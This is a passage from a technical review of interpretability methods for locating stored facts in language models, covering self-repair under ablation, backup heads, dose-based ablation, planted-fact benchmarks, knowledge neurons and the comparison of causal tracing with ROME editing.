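Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model family, but the amount varied from token to token for the same head. For some heads, the direct effect barely predicted the damage from removal, and on some tokens the model did better with a head removed. Rushing and Nanda therefore reject simple rules such as "later layers restore 70%". The Chinchilla figure is an average, so dividing a component's ablation effect by 0.3 does not recover its true contribution.

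Part of the repair needs no other component at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length, a step called layer normalization. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the divisor falls to some smaller $S'$ and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else changes,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

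Suppose the correct word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and the 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution.

The size of this effect depends on what replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor fell on 91% of those tokens when they substituted the head's output from unrelated text, on 99% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zero. For another head, in the last layer, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct word's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it.

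Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% to normalization, but the figure is imprecise because they describe it once as a share of self-repair and once as a share of the head's direct effect. If later changes restore 60% of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is half of the self-repair. They also limited each token's ratio to between 0 and 100%, and advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists.

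Much of the remainder comes from small numbers of MLP neurons that normally lower the correct word's score, but do so less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most responsive neuron in the last layer offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied with the prompt. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens.

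Incomplete repair is tolerable when looking for the main components of a circuit, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and 30% of a large effect is still visible. Errors are more likely near the cut-off, where uneven repair can reorder components with similar effects. When layers are ranked for a single fact, their effects are often similar enough for this to happen.

### Backups and opponents

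In Chinchilla, the late MLP layers and the attention layers that contribute more after an ablation produce the same result in different ways. Suppose component X adds 1.0 to the logit of "Paris" and a later component Y changes its output when X is removed. In the table, Y is either an opponent that counteracts X or a backup that becomes active when X is removed.

| Role of Y | State of the model | Added by X | Added by Y | Sum |
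|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Intact | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Opponent | X removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Backup | Intact | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Backup | X removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Whether Y is an opponent or a backup, removing X lowers the logit by 0.3 and the self-repair formula gives 0.7. If Y is an opponent, X's net effect in the intact model is 0.3, and its direct effect overstates this. If Y is a backup, X normally supplies the whole contribution, and ablation understates it. Removing X and Y together distinguishes the cases, because the logit then falls by 0.3 if Y is an opponent and by 1.0 if Y is a backup.

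Evidence for backups comes from the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, where the name mover heads copy the correct name into the answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main name movers lowers the correct name's lead by only 0.28, from 2.57. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

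Gong and colleagues prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone as an irrelevant component. No score that relies only on these measurements, including attribution patching, can tell the two apart. They therefore measure the effect of removing each head with the name movers in place and again without them, and rank heads by how much the effect grows.

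This ranking scored 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means every known backup ranks above every other head. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads and not to damage in general. But the original ranking's average precision, which depends more on the top of the list, was 0.557 out of 1, so several heads that aren't known backups ranked highly.

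The method also requires the experimenter to specify the main components in advance. Earlier researchers had worked these out by hand for the John and Mary task, but in an experiment to locate a fact, they are what the experimenter is trying to find.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent compensation is mostly opposition that existed before the ablation. They asked four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) to judge statements as true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed only in the object. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict.

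Instead of only removing a core neuron, they set it to a series of values. Let $a$ be its activation on a statement and $a'$ its activation on the partner, with midpoint $m = (a + a')/2$ and contrast $\Delta = a' - a$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ then corresponds to a dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1, somewhat confusingly, leaves the neuron at its normal value. A dose of 0 sets it halfway between its values for the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes true from false, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value for the partner statement.

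At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution $E$ of a later neuron, or of a similar small unit inside an attention or MLP layer. They replaced that unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, under the corresponding dose, and recorded how much of the correct verdict's lead disappeared. The contributions followed

$$E = \text{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}$ is what the unit contributes through other routes, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to the core. A unit with positive $\gamma$ passes the core's signal on, while a unit with negative $\gamma$, called a counterweight, opposes the signal in proportion to the signal's size.

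Of the 81 later units that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. To test whether the response was a straight line, they fitted a line to each unit at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the unit's contribution at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. A unit that responded only once the signal was gone would have produced a bend.

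They found the same pattern in the John and Mary circuit. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They conclude that the backup heads were already at work in the intact model. This seems to contradict the dormant backups of Gong and colleagues, but one head can fit both descriptions. If $\text{own}$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is −0.5, the head contributes $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$ in the intact model and 0.5 at a dose of 0. It therefore looks dormant before the ablation and active after it, even though its response is linear in the dose throughout.

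Gong and colleagues also held their selected heads at their normal outputs after removing the name movers, and the correct name's lead fell sharply. This confirms that the repair depends on the change in those heads. The experiment can't show whether the heads switched on or stopped opposing the correct name, because holding them at their normal outputs would undo either change. Only intermediate doses can distinguish the two, so Ahmad and colleagues' experiment is better on this point.

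Their evidence is still narrow, because it comes from one research group and, apart from the heads in GPT-2 small, from one task, with the verdict read at one position. The task is to judge statements, and judging one about the Eiffel Tower doesn't require the model to produce "Paris". The 81 units aren't a random sample, because Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". The response is linear only between doses of 1 and −1 and flattens beyond that. The researchers also say they can't rule out that some units have almost no link to the core in the intact model and start working only after an ablation.

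Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalization, compared with Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures probably don't conflict, because setting one neuron to its value on another statement needn't reduce the norm of the residual stream, while removing a whole head usually does.

Facts with many possible objects pose a further difficulty. True and false lie on a single axis, but an object such as Paris has thousands of alternatives. Ahmad and colleagues work out that with more than two classes, the same replacement is a different dose for each later unit.

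### Choosing the replacement value

The dose formula only changes units, so it remains useful for comparing replacement values even if the straight-line law turns out to be limited. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on its false partner. Then $m = 4$, $\Delta = -4$ and $\lambda(v) = (v - 4)/2$. The last column shows a counterweight with $\text{own} = 0.1$ and $\gamma = -0.5$.

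| Value given to the core neuron | $v$ | Dose | Contribution of the counterweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal value | 6 | 1 | −0.40 |
| Its average over many prompts | 5 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| The midpoint of the pair | 4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Its value on the partner | 2 | −1 | 0.60 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | 1.10 |

Replacing the neuron with its average moves it only a quarter of the way from its value on the true statement to its value on the false one. Setting it to zero moves it 1.5 times as far as a full swap, which puts it further toward "false" than it is on the false statement. The counterweight seems to compensate by 0.25 after the first ablation and by 1.5 after the second, though the second figure is an extrapolation because a dose of −2 lies outside the range where the line holds. A report that said only that the neuron was "ablated" would leave out this sixfold difference.

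The dose also changes from pair to pair. If the activations were 6 and 5 instead, setting the neuron to zero would be a dose of −11, and replacing it with its average of 5 would be a full swap. In the models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, replacing a neuron with its average gave doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude, although the average dose over a balanced set of statements is about zero.

Replacing a neuron's value with its value on a randomly chosen prompt, often called resample ablation, has a different problem. If half of the other prompts are true and half are false, the replacement is about equally likely to leave the neuron near its normal value or to switch it to roughly its value on the opposite kind of prompt. The doses average about zero, but the dose in a typical run is near 1 or −1.

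Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, choose the replacement by optimisation. For a component $A$, they search for the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on prompt $x$, $M_A(x, a)$ is its output with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. They reason that an ablation can do damage in two ways. It deletes what the component knew about the prompt, and it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Every constant deletes the same information, because no constant depends on the prompt. Any damage beyond that of the best constant must then come from spoofing. The argument also covers random replacements, whose average damage can't be lower than that of the best constant.

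On the John and Mary task, replacing the median component's value with the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the average and 17.7% as much as using the value from a random prompt. If Li and Janson are right, most of the damage in ordinary ablations comes from the inserted values. Their ranking of components agreed best with the ranking from matched-prompt replacement, the method that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend, with a rank correlation of 0.907, against 0.590 for zero. Li and Janson then used an optimal constant instead of noise to corrupt the subject in GPT-2 XL. Restoring five attention layers at the last token recovered up to 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% under noise.

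The optimal constant retains whatever is common to all the prompts. If every prompt asks for a city and a component always raises the logits of cities, the optimal constant will go on raising them, and the component will look unimportant. A constant of 4 is neutral for the pair above but is a full swap for a pair with activations of 8 and 4. The method also does not prevent self-repair, because later components still react to the change. The search may even favour values to which they adapt well.

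The best replacement value depends on the purpose. Using a value from a matched prompt helps show where a model distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum, whereas using zero tests the component's whole contribution, including effects unrelated to the particular fact.

### Several mechanisms that add up

A fact may have no single location for even a perfect ablation to find. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied which components write the answer at the last token of prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b and measured direct effects, splitting each attention head's output by the tokens it reads from.

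They found four mechanisms. Subject heads read mostly from the subject and raise the scores of facts about it, whether or not those facts answer the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some of these heads still raise the score of "basketball". Relation heads read from the words after the subject and raise the scores of many answers of the right type, such as various countries, mostly regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers also raise the scores of many answers of the right type.

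Each mechanism raises the scores of the correct answer and some wrong ones, and the correct answer wins because it is the only one they all raise. Some invented numbers for the Colosseum illustrate this.

| Source | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the subject heads makes "Italy" tie with "Spain", and removing the relation heads makes it tie with "Rome". The location the experiment finds for the fact therefore depends on which wrong answer is used in the logit difference. Measured against "Spain", the whole lead of 2 comes from the subject heads and none from the relation heads, while the reverse is true against "Rome".

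The choice of replacement also matters. Chughtai and colleagues patched the strongest relation heads and found no average loss of performance, as they expected for heads that ignore the subject. Zeroing those heads would remove their contribution to predicting countries, so it could make them look essential. Preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

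If "stored" refers to the link between the Colosseum and Italy, it is reasonable to treat only the subject heads as relevant, because the relation heads contain no information about the Colosseum. But the subject heads may not store the link either, since they extract it from a representation that earlier layers built at the subject. The relation heads are still part of the explanation for why the model answers "Italy".

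The study's dataset is small and handwritten, and Chughtai and colleagues counted the model as correct on a prompt if the right answer was among its ten highest logits. The boundaries between types of head depend on a threshold. A subject head, for example, must get more than ten times as much of its effect from the subject as from the relation. Direct effects also leave out how later layers respond, including the late MLP layers that push the top answer down.

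The additive picture fits an early result from causal tracing. Meng and colleagues found that restoring a single MLP layer at the last subject token did almost nothing, while restoring ten together undid about a third of the damage. If any one of those layers were enough to supply the fact, restoring it alone would have brought the answer back, so the layers are probably not purely redundant. More likely, they each contribute a little or depend on one another, and in either case no single layer contains the fact.

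## Checks against planted facts, random controls and other methods

Nobody knows which weights of a pretrained model store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so an experimenter who finds a tracing peak at layer 17 has no known answer to check it against. Comparing the peak with another method's result is circular, as Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) note in *LACUNA*, because this measures only whether the two methods agree, and both may be wrong.

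Researchers have tried to get around this by writing information into weights they chose, comparing the components they find with control sets, and checking whether different kinds of methods agree.

### Writing a sentence into chosen weights

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted new information in known neurons. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a separate copy of the model, picked 1% of its MLP neurons at random, and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model could recite the sentence. (A neuron is one entry of the vector between the two matrices of an MLP layer, and its output weights are the column of the second matrix that it multiplies.)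 Everything else was frozen, so the new information had to be in the chosen 1%.

Chang and colleagues then used each of five methods to select 1% of the neurons in every layer, and counted how many of the planted neurons it found. One method zeroes each neuron in turn, one ranks neurons by the size of their activation, and one uses integrated gradients. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, learn switches for all the neurons together, turning off as many as possible while the model can still recite the sentence. They repeated the test with 0.1% of the neurons. The table gives the percentage of planted neurons each method found.

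| Method | GPT-2 XL, 1% planted | GPT-2 XL, 0.1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 1% planted | Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7 | 47.5 | 36.8 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 19.3 | 35.4 | 39.9 | 48.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.3 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 29.3 |
| Zeroing one at a time | 4.1 | 14.3 | not run | not run |
| Activation size | 2.1 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

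Every method beats chance, most by a wide margin. But each method selects about as many neurons as the experimenters planted, so the share of planted neurons it finds is also roughly the share of its picks that are correct. In GPT-2 XL, 1% of the neurons is 3,072. About 910 of Hard Concrete's picks are correct and about 2,160 are wrong, while integrated gradients has about 130 correct picks.

Some of the picks scored as wrong may be neurons that the recitation depends on. The frozen neurons don't hold the new information, but they still supply the grammar of the sentence and whatever the model already knew about viruses. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the neurons they trained may contribute nothing.

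Causal tracing wasn't among the five methods, and this test couldn't have been used to score it, because the planted neurons are spread over every layer, so there is no correct layer to find. A fair test of tracing would train each fact into a single layer, check that the model still answers correctly when the question is worded in several ways, and see whether the tracing peak moves when the experimenter puts the fact in a different layer.

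### Deleting text the model memorized by itself

A network may store planted information differently from information it learned in pretraining. Chang and colleagues therefore also collected passages that models recite almost word for word, such as quotations, licence terms and postal addresses. They found 505 for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. For each passage, in every layer except the lowest, they zeroed the 0.5% of neurons that a method ranked highest. The table shows the resulting drop in the model's accuracy, in percentage points, on the target passage and on average across all the other memorized passages.

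| Method | GPT-2 XL, target | GPT-2 XL, others | Pythia-6.9B, target | Pythia-6.9B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation size | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Removing a random 0.5% of neurons has almost no effect on these models, so the damage depends on which neurons are removed. The methods rank in nearly the same order as in the planted test. This agreement is reassuring about Hard Concrete, which has an advantage in the removal test because it also learns by switching neurons off.

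None of the methods isolates a single passage. An average loss of 14.7 points across hundreds of other passages is large, and it falls mostly on related text. In GPT-2 XL, deleting one postal address damaged other addresses, and the poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with one another. The methods may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for similar passages, in which case no method could separate them. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

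Chang and colleagues also compared disabling about 300 neurons in a single layer of GPT-2 XL with disabling the same number spread over 47 layers. Disabling them in a single layer did much less damage to the target passage, except in the first layer, where it damaged every passage. This fits the earlier finding that restoring a single MLP layer at the subject does almost nothing. But Chang and colleagues searched only the MLP layers, and they note that reciting 48 tokens in order isn't the same as knowing a fact that the model can express in many ways.

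### Planted personal records

Boglioni and colleagues planted something closer to facts. They took 1,200 synthetic profiles from an existing collection, with details such as a birth city, a phone number and an email address, and trained them into OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They divided the profiles into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Text about a person could change only the weights given to that person's group, while ordinary text could change all the weights.

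They used these models to test unlearning, which tries to make a model forget chosen information. For each method, they checked whether the weights it changed were the ones that held the profiles to be forgotten. The score is the probability that a random planted weight ranks above a random other weight, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515. A simple method that had access to the answer key scored 0.915, and its deletions were harder to reverse. After further training on other people's records, the model it had edited leaked the fewest of the email addresses meant to be forgotten.

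One of the three methods, AlphaEdit, builds on ROME and changes whole layers chosen on the basis of earlier tracing work. Its score doesn't test causal tracing, because Boglioni and colleagues didn't run tracing on their models. They took the advice to edit early and middle layers from the paper that introduced AlphaEdit. They also scattered the planted weights at random, so no choice of layers could have separated those weights from the rest. The result does show that a method can stop a model from giving an answer while mostly changing weights that don't hold it.

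### A benchmark with few facts in it

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) present in *MIB*, compares locating methods on common tasks and models. In its circuit track, a method proposes a set of components $C$, and the experimenters replace everything outside the set with activations from a different prompt. With $m$ as the logit difference, $N$ the whole network and $\varnothing$ the network with everything replaced, the score is

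$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

They compute it for sets from 0.1% to 100% of the network and take the area under the curve, so a method scores well if small sets preserve the behaviour. This tests whether a set is sufficient for the behaviour, which doesn't require knowing the correct circuit. They do know it for one model, which they trained to solve the John and Mary task through a circuit they had designed.

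The track has four tasks: John and Mary, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and school science questions. Only the science questions draw much on stored knowledge, and in those the prompt lists the possible answers and the model replies with a letter. A method that scores well on them may therefore have found how the model picks letters rather than where it stores facts. None of the tasks gives the model a subject and a relation and asks it to supply the object.

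Attribution methods and methods that learn masks performed best, and masks also did well in the planted test. The result for attribution may not hold for facts, because Zhang and Wang found attribution patching much less accurate on factual prompts than on names. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that was built on the benchmark and scored circuits by the same area under the curve, so a high score there also measures sufficiency rather than storage.

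### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons responsible for individual facts in BERT, a 12-layer model that fills in missing words. They scored the MLP neurons at the blank in prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __" using integrated gradients, along a path from zero to each neuron's normal value. Each fact had about nine wordings on average, and they kept only neurons that scored highly in most of them, to discard those that respond to phrasing.

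The search returned an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864. Dai and colleagues adjusted the share of a fact's wordings in which a neuron had to appear until the average fell between two and five, so the small number is not a finding about BERT. The effects of changing the neurons are better evidence. Setting them to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Dai and colleagues also tested a comparison set of about as many neurons, picked by activation size. Setting those to zero lowered the probability by 1.5%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.3%.

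Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. This means that nearly a third of a typical fact's neurons also appear for another fact with the same relation. Those neurons may have more to do with capitals in general, for example, than with Dublin being the capital of Ireland.

### The same search applied to grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied this search to a grammatical rule instead of a fact. It used 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a word like "this" or "these" agrees with its noun, as in "this horse" and "these horses". In BERT, the search picked out the same neuron in every case with "these" or "those", and another neuron in 93% of the cases with "this" and 75% with "that". By the paper's measures, grammar was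 about as concentrated as facts, and the neurons lay in the same upper layers.

Zeroing the plural neuron made words such as "both" and "several" less likely and most singular words more likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but appears more often with plurals. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the rule of grammar.

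The interventions rarely changed the model's answer. On the grammar sentences, they changed at most 5.2% of its choices. On facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits produced the intended answer in between 1.66% and 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A 29% drop in an answer's probability is compatible with these results, because it would lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, which is often still the highest.

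They conclude that MLP layers hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The evidence supports the narrower claim that finding knowledge neurons doesn't show that they hold a fact. The low rate of changed answers is weaker evidence, since later layers may compensate for a zeroed neuron. Whether a stored tendency to say "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is" counts as knowledge also depends partly on how knowledge is defined.

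Niu and colleagues also applied the 2022 study's style of causal tracing to grammatical sentences, and the division between an early MLP site and a late attention site disappeared. Many factual prompts didn't show this division either, which is consistent with what Saynova and colleagues found when they separated recall from guessing.

### What a control set has to match

A located set can look important because removing any set of that size does damage. The experimenter should therefore remove many random sets of equal size and see where the located set falls among them. If $b$ of $N$ random sets do at least as much damage, the probability of doing so well by luck is about

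$$p = \frac{b + 1}{N + 1}$$

so a set that beats all of 99 random ones has $p = 0.01$. The sizes must match because damage grows with the number of neurons removed. It's also sensible to draw the random neurons from the same layers, because the first layer matters to almost any output.

Dai and colleagues used a comparison set of the right size, but they chose its neurons for high activation rather than at random. These neurons were nearly as active on unrelated text (2.24) as on text stating the fact (2.47), and even facts with different relations shared about half of them. Integrated gradients did better than this set, so it is a better guide than activation size, but the result doesn't show how an ordinary set of neurons in the same layers would have done.

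A random set is still a weak control. The search picks the best few from tens of thousands of neurons, so it will find influential ones whether or not they have anything to do with the fact. A better control is a set that the same search found for a different fact. If zeroing the neurons for Italy's capital lowers the probability of "Dublin" nearly as much as zeroing those for Ireland's, the neurons support the country-capital relation in general rather than either fact. Lu and colleagues applied the same idea when they inserted an expert's contribution from another fact and recovered nothing. Researchers also need random controls when they judge a location by how well an edit works there.

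### Swapping weights instead of activations

Activation patching can't easily tell a component that holds information from one that collects it from earlier layers. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, intervene on the weights instead. They take a base model and a version of it with further training, give both the same prompt, and copy one component's weights from the trained version into the base model. With $F$ as the score of the behaviour, the effect of component $c$ is

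$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with trained } c) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{trained}) - F(\text{base})}$$

This score has the same form as the scaled tracing effect, with the trained model in place of the clean run. A component that only passes on information from earlier layers should score low, because those layers don't supply that information in the base model.

Sun and colleagues studied instruction following rather than factual recall. They found that the weights that mattered were in early layers, while attention heads in middle layers gathered the signal and later components turned it into a response. For facts, one could train a model on a new fact, then copy the changed layers into the original model one at a time. That would show where the extra training stored the fact, but pretraining might have stored it elsewhere. The test could also miss layers that only work together, since a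 trained layer may depend on changes in earlier layers.

Sun and colleagues compare weight patching with activation patching. They score both methods by how closely the model's internal state matches a single direction, which they computed from prompts with and without instructions. If that direction captures something other than following instructions, both methods will be wrong in the same way.

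Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose a fact could be in any of ten regions, and each of two methods picks the right one half the time and otherwise picks one of the nine wrong ones at random. With independent errors, they agree on the right region with probability $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and on a wrong one with probability $9 \times (0.5/9)^2 \approx 0.028$, so they are right 90% of the time when they agree. If a shared flaw makes both pick the same wrong region whenever either is wrong, they always agree but are still right only half the time.

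Agreement between methods for locating facts is weaker evidence when the methods have more in common. Attribution patching approximates activation patching, so the two should agree even where activation patching gives misleading results. Two searches that cover only MLP layers will both report MLP layers. Park and Jo report that tracing, gradients and knockout agree in masked diffusion models, but the value of that agreement depends on how much the three methods share, such as the prompts and the answer whose probability they measure.

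### Checking that the patching itself works

Some errors come from the procedure rather than the interpretation. Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) checked for these in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, a study of maths questions with typos. They took questions that a model answers correctly without the typos and wrongly with them, and copied activations from the clean run into the run with typos, one layer at a time. They also ran an identity patch, which restores all the layers at once and so should recover the clean answer. They treated the layer results as confirmed only if the identity patch recovered at least 80% of the failed questions.

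| Model | Failed questions recovered by the identity patch | Passes at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 100% | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | no |
| Mistral-7B | at most 65% | no |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% | no |

Three of the five models failed the check, and without it their curves would have looked like any others. One plausible reason for the failures is that a typing error can change the number of tokens in a question, so clean and faulty activations may not line up. The threshold is a convention, and the two models that passed were tested on 50 or 100 questions, so a result near 80% could fall on either side by chance.

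Labiosa and colleagues also replaced the clean activations with random noise, to see how often the model recovers the answer without any clean information. In a larger Qwen2.5 model, with 14 billion weights, the identity patch recovered 85.0% and random noise recovered 20.5%. Restoring single layers in the last third of the network recovered 42.3%. That is about half of the identity patch's recovery, but only about a third after subtracting the noise result from both, $(42.3 - 20.5)/(85.0 - 20.5)$.

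Tracing studies of facts could run both checks with almost no extra computation. Gaussian noising keeps the prompt the same length, and the answer is usually one token, so restoring every layer at every position must return exactly the clean probability. A lower probability points to a mistake in the code, such as saving an activation at one point in a layer and restoring it at another. The pass mark for facts could therefore be close to 100%. The noise check is more informative because it would show how much of the value in each heatmap cell any disturbance there would produce. A trace can pass both checks and still peak at a layer that only carries the subject's identity forward.

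## Comparing tracing peaks with the layers where edits work

If tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, changing the weights there should work better than changing them elsewhere. Meng and colleagues found that, on average, tracing effects and the success of ROME, their method for rewriting one fact, both peaked in the middle layers at the last subject token. But the averages could agree even if tracing a particular fact didn't predict where best to edit it, so Hase and colleagues traced and edited the same facts one by one.

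### Tracing and editing the same 652 facts

Hase et al. (2023) used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and about a tenth of CounterFact. They kept a fact only if the right answer appeared in the first 36 tokens the model generated, which left 652 facts. For each fact, they measured the scaled tracing effect at every layer, restoring five MLP layers at a time. They also used ROME to replace the true object with a false one at each of nine layers: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. This gives 5,868 combinations of fact and layer, each with a tracing effect and an editing result.

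The main measure of editing is the rewrite score, the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that the edit achieves:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new})}$$

If an edit raises "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.95 after "The Eiffel Tower is in", the score is 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95.

The tracing peaks varied widely between facts, and many were in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the layers (4 to 9) where ROME and its successor MEMIT can edit GPT-J successfully. If the peaks were a good guide to where to edit, ROME at layer 6 should work best on facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6.

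Across the 652 facts, the correlation between the tracing effect at layer 6 and the rewrite score there was −0.13, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 tended to be very slightly harder to edit there, but this linear relationship accounts for under 2% of the variation in rewrite scores (the square of the correlation). The correlation is unlikely to be pure chance, but with 652 facts, any correlation beyond about 0.08 in either direction passes the usual significance test. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

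Hase and colleagues then put all the layers together in a regression, a formula for predicting one quantity from others. If nothing is known about a combination, the best guess of its rewrite score is the overall average, and the average squared error of that guess is the variance. A regression's $R^2$ is the share of this squared error that extra information removes, from 0% (no improvement) to 100% (every guess exact).

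| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

In the first row, the prediction for each combination is the average score of its layer. In the last row, the prediction comes from a straight line, fitted separately for each layer, that relates the score to the tracing effect. Using the tracing effect as well as the layer removes another 0.1 percentage points of the squared error. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.073 for predictions from the layer and 0.315 for predictions from the tracing effect.

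### Is there anything left for tracing to explain?

ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last. Since eight of the nine layers scored almost the same, it seems odd at first that the choice of layer explains so much of the variation in scores.

The reported errors show where the 94.7% comes from. A typical error of 0.073 with 5.3% of the variance unexplained implies a total variance of $0.073^2 / 0.053$, or about 0.10. If eight layers score around 0.98 on average and the ninth scores lower by $d$, the variance between layers is

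$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times \tfrac{8}{9} \times d^2$$

For this to equal 94.7% of 0.10, $d$ has to be about 0.98, so the average score at layer 28 must be close to zero. The score is so low because ROME changes one MLP layer's output at the last subject token, and after layer 28, the final layer, no attention remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. An edit there almost has to fail unless the subject comes last in the prompt. The 94.7% therefore mostly reflects ROME's failure in the last layer and is of little help in choosing among the other eight.

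This weakens the headline comparison, because when nearly every edit succeeds, good and mediocre locations both score close to 1, leaving only tiny differences for a locating method to predict. Hase and colleagues made the problem worse by tuning each editing method at layer 6 to score high, up to a limit of 99%.

A fairer test needs editing results that vary more within a layer, and the same paper reports several. The paraphrase score applies the rewrite formula to reworded prompts, some of which begin with unrelated text. The neighbourhood score measures how well the edit leaves answers about similar subjects unchanged. Constrained fine-tuning changes one layer's weights by gradient descent and limits how far each weight can move. The table's last column divides tracing's gain by the variance that the layer leaves unexplained. Otherwise, the gain could look small merely because the layer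 already explains nearly all the variance.

| Editing method and score | Layer alone | Layer and tracing | Tracing's share of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, rewrite | 94.7% | 94.8% | about 2% |
| ROME, paraphrase | 27.9% | 30.3% | about 3% |
| ROME, neighbourhood | 1.1% | 1.5% | under 1% |
| Fine-tuning, rewrite | 75.6% | 75.8% | under 1% |
| Fine-tuning, paraphrase | 6.1% | 6.3% | under 1% |

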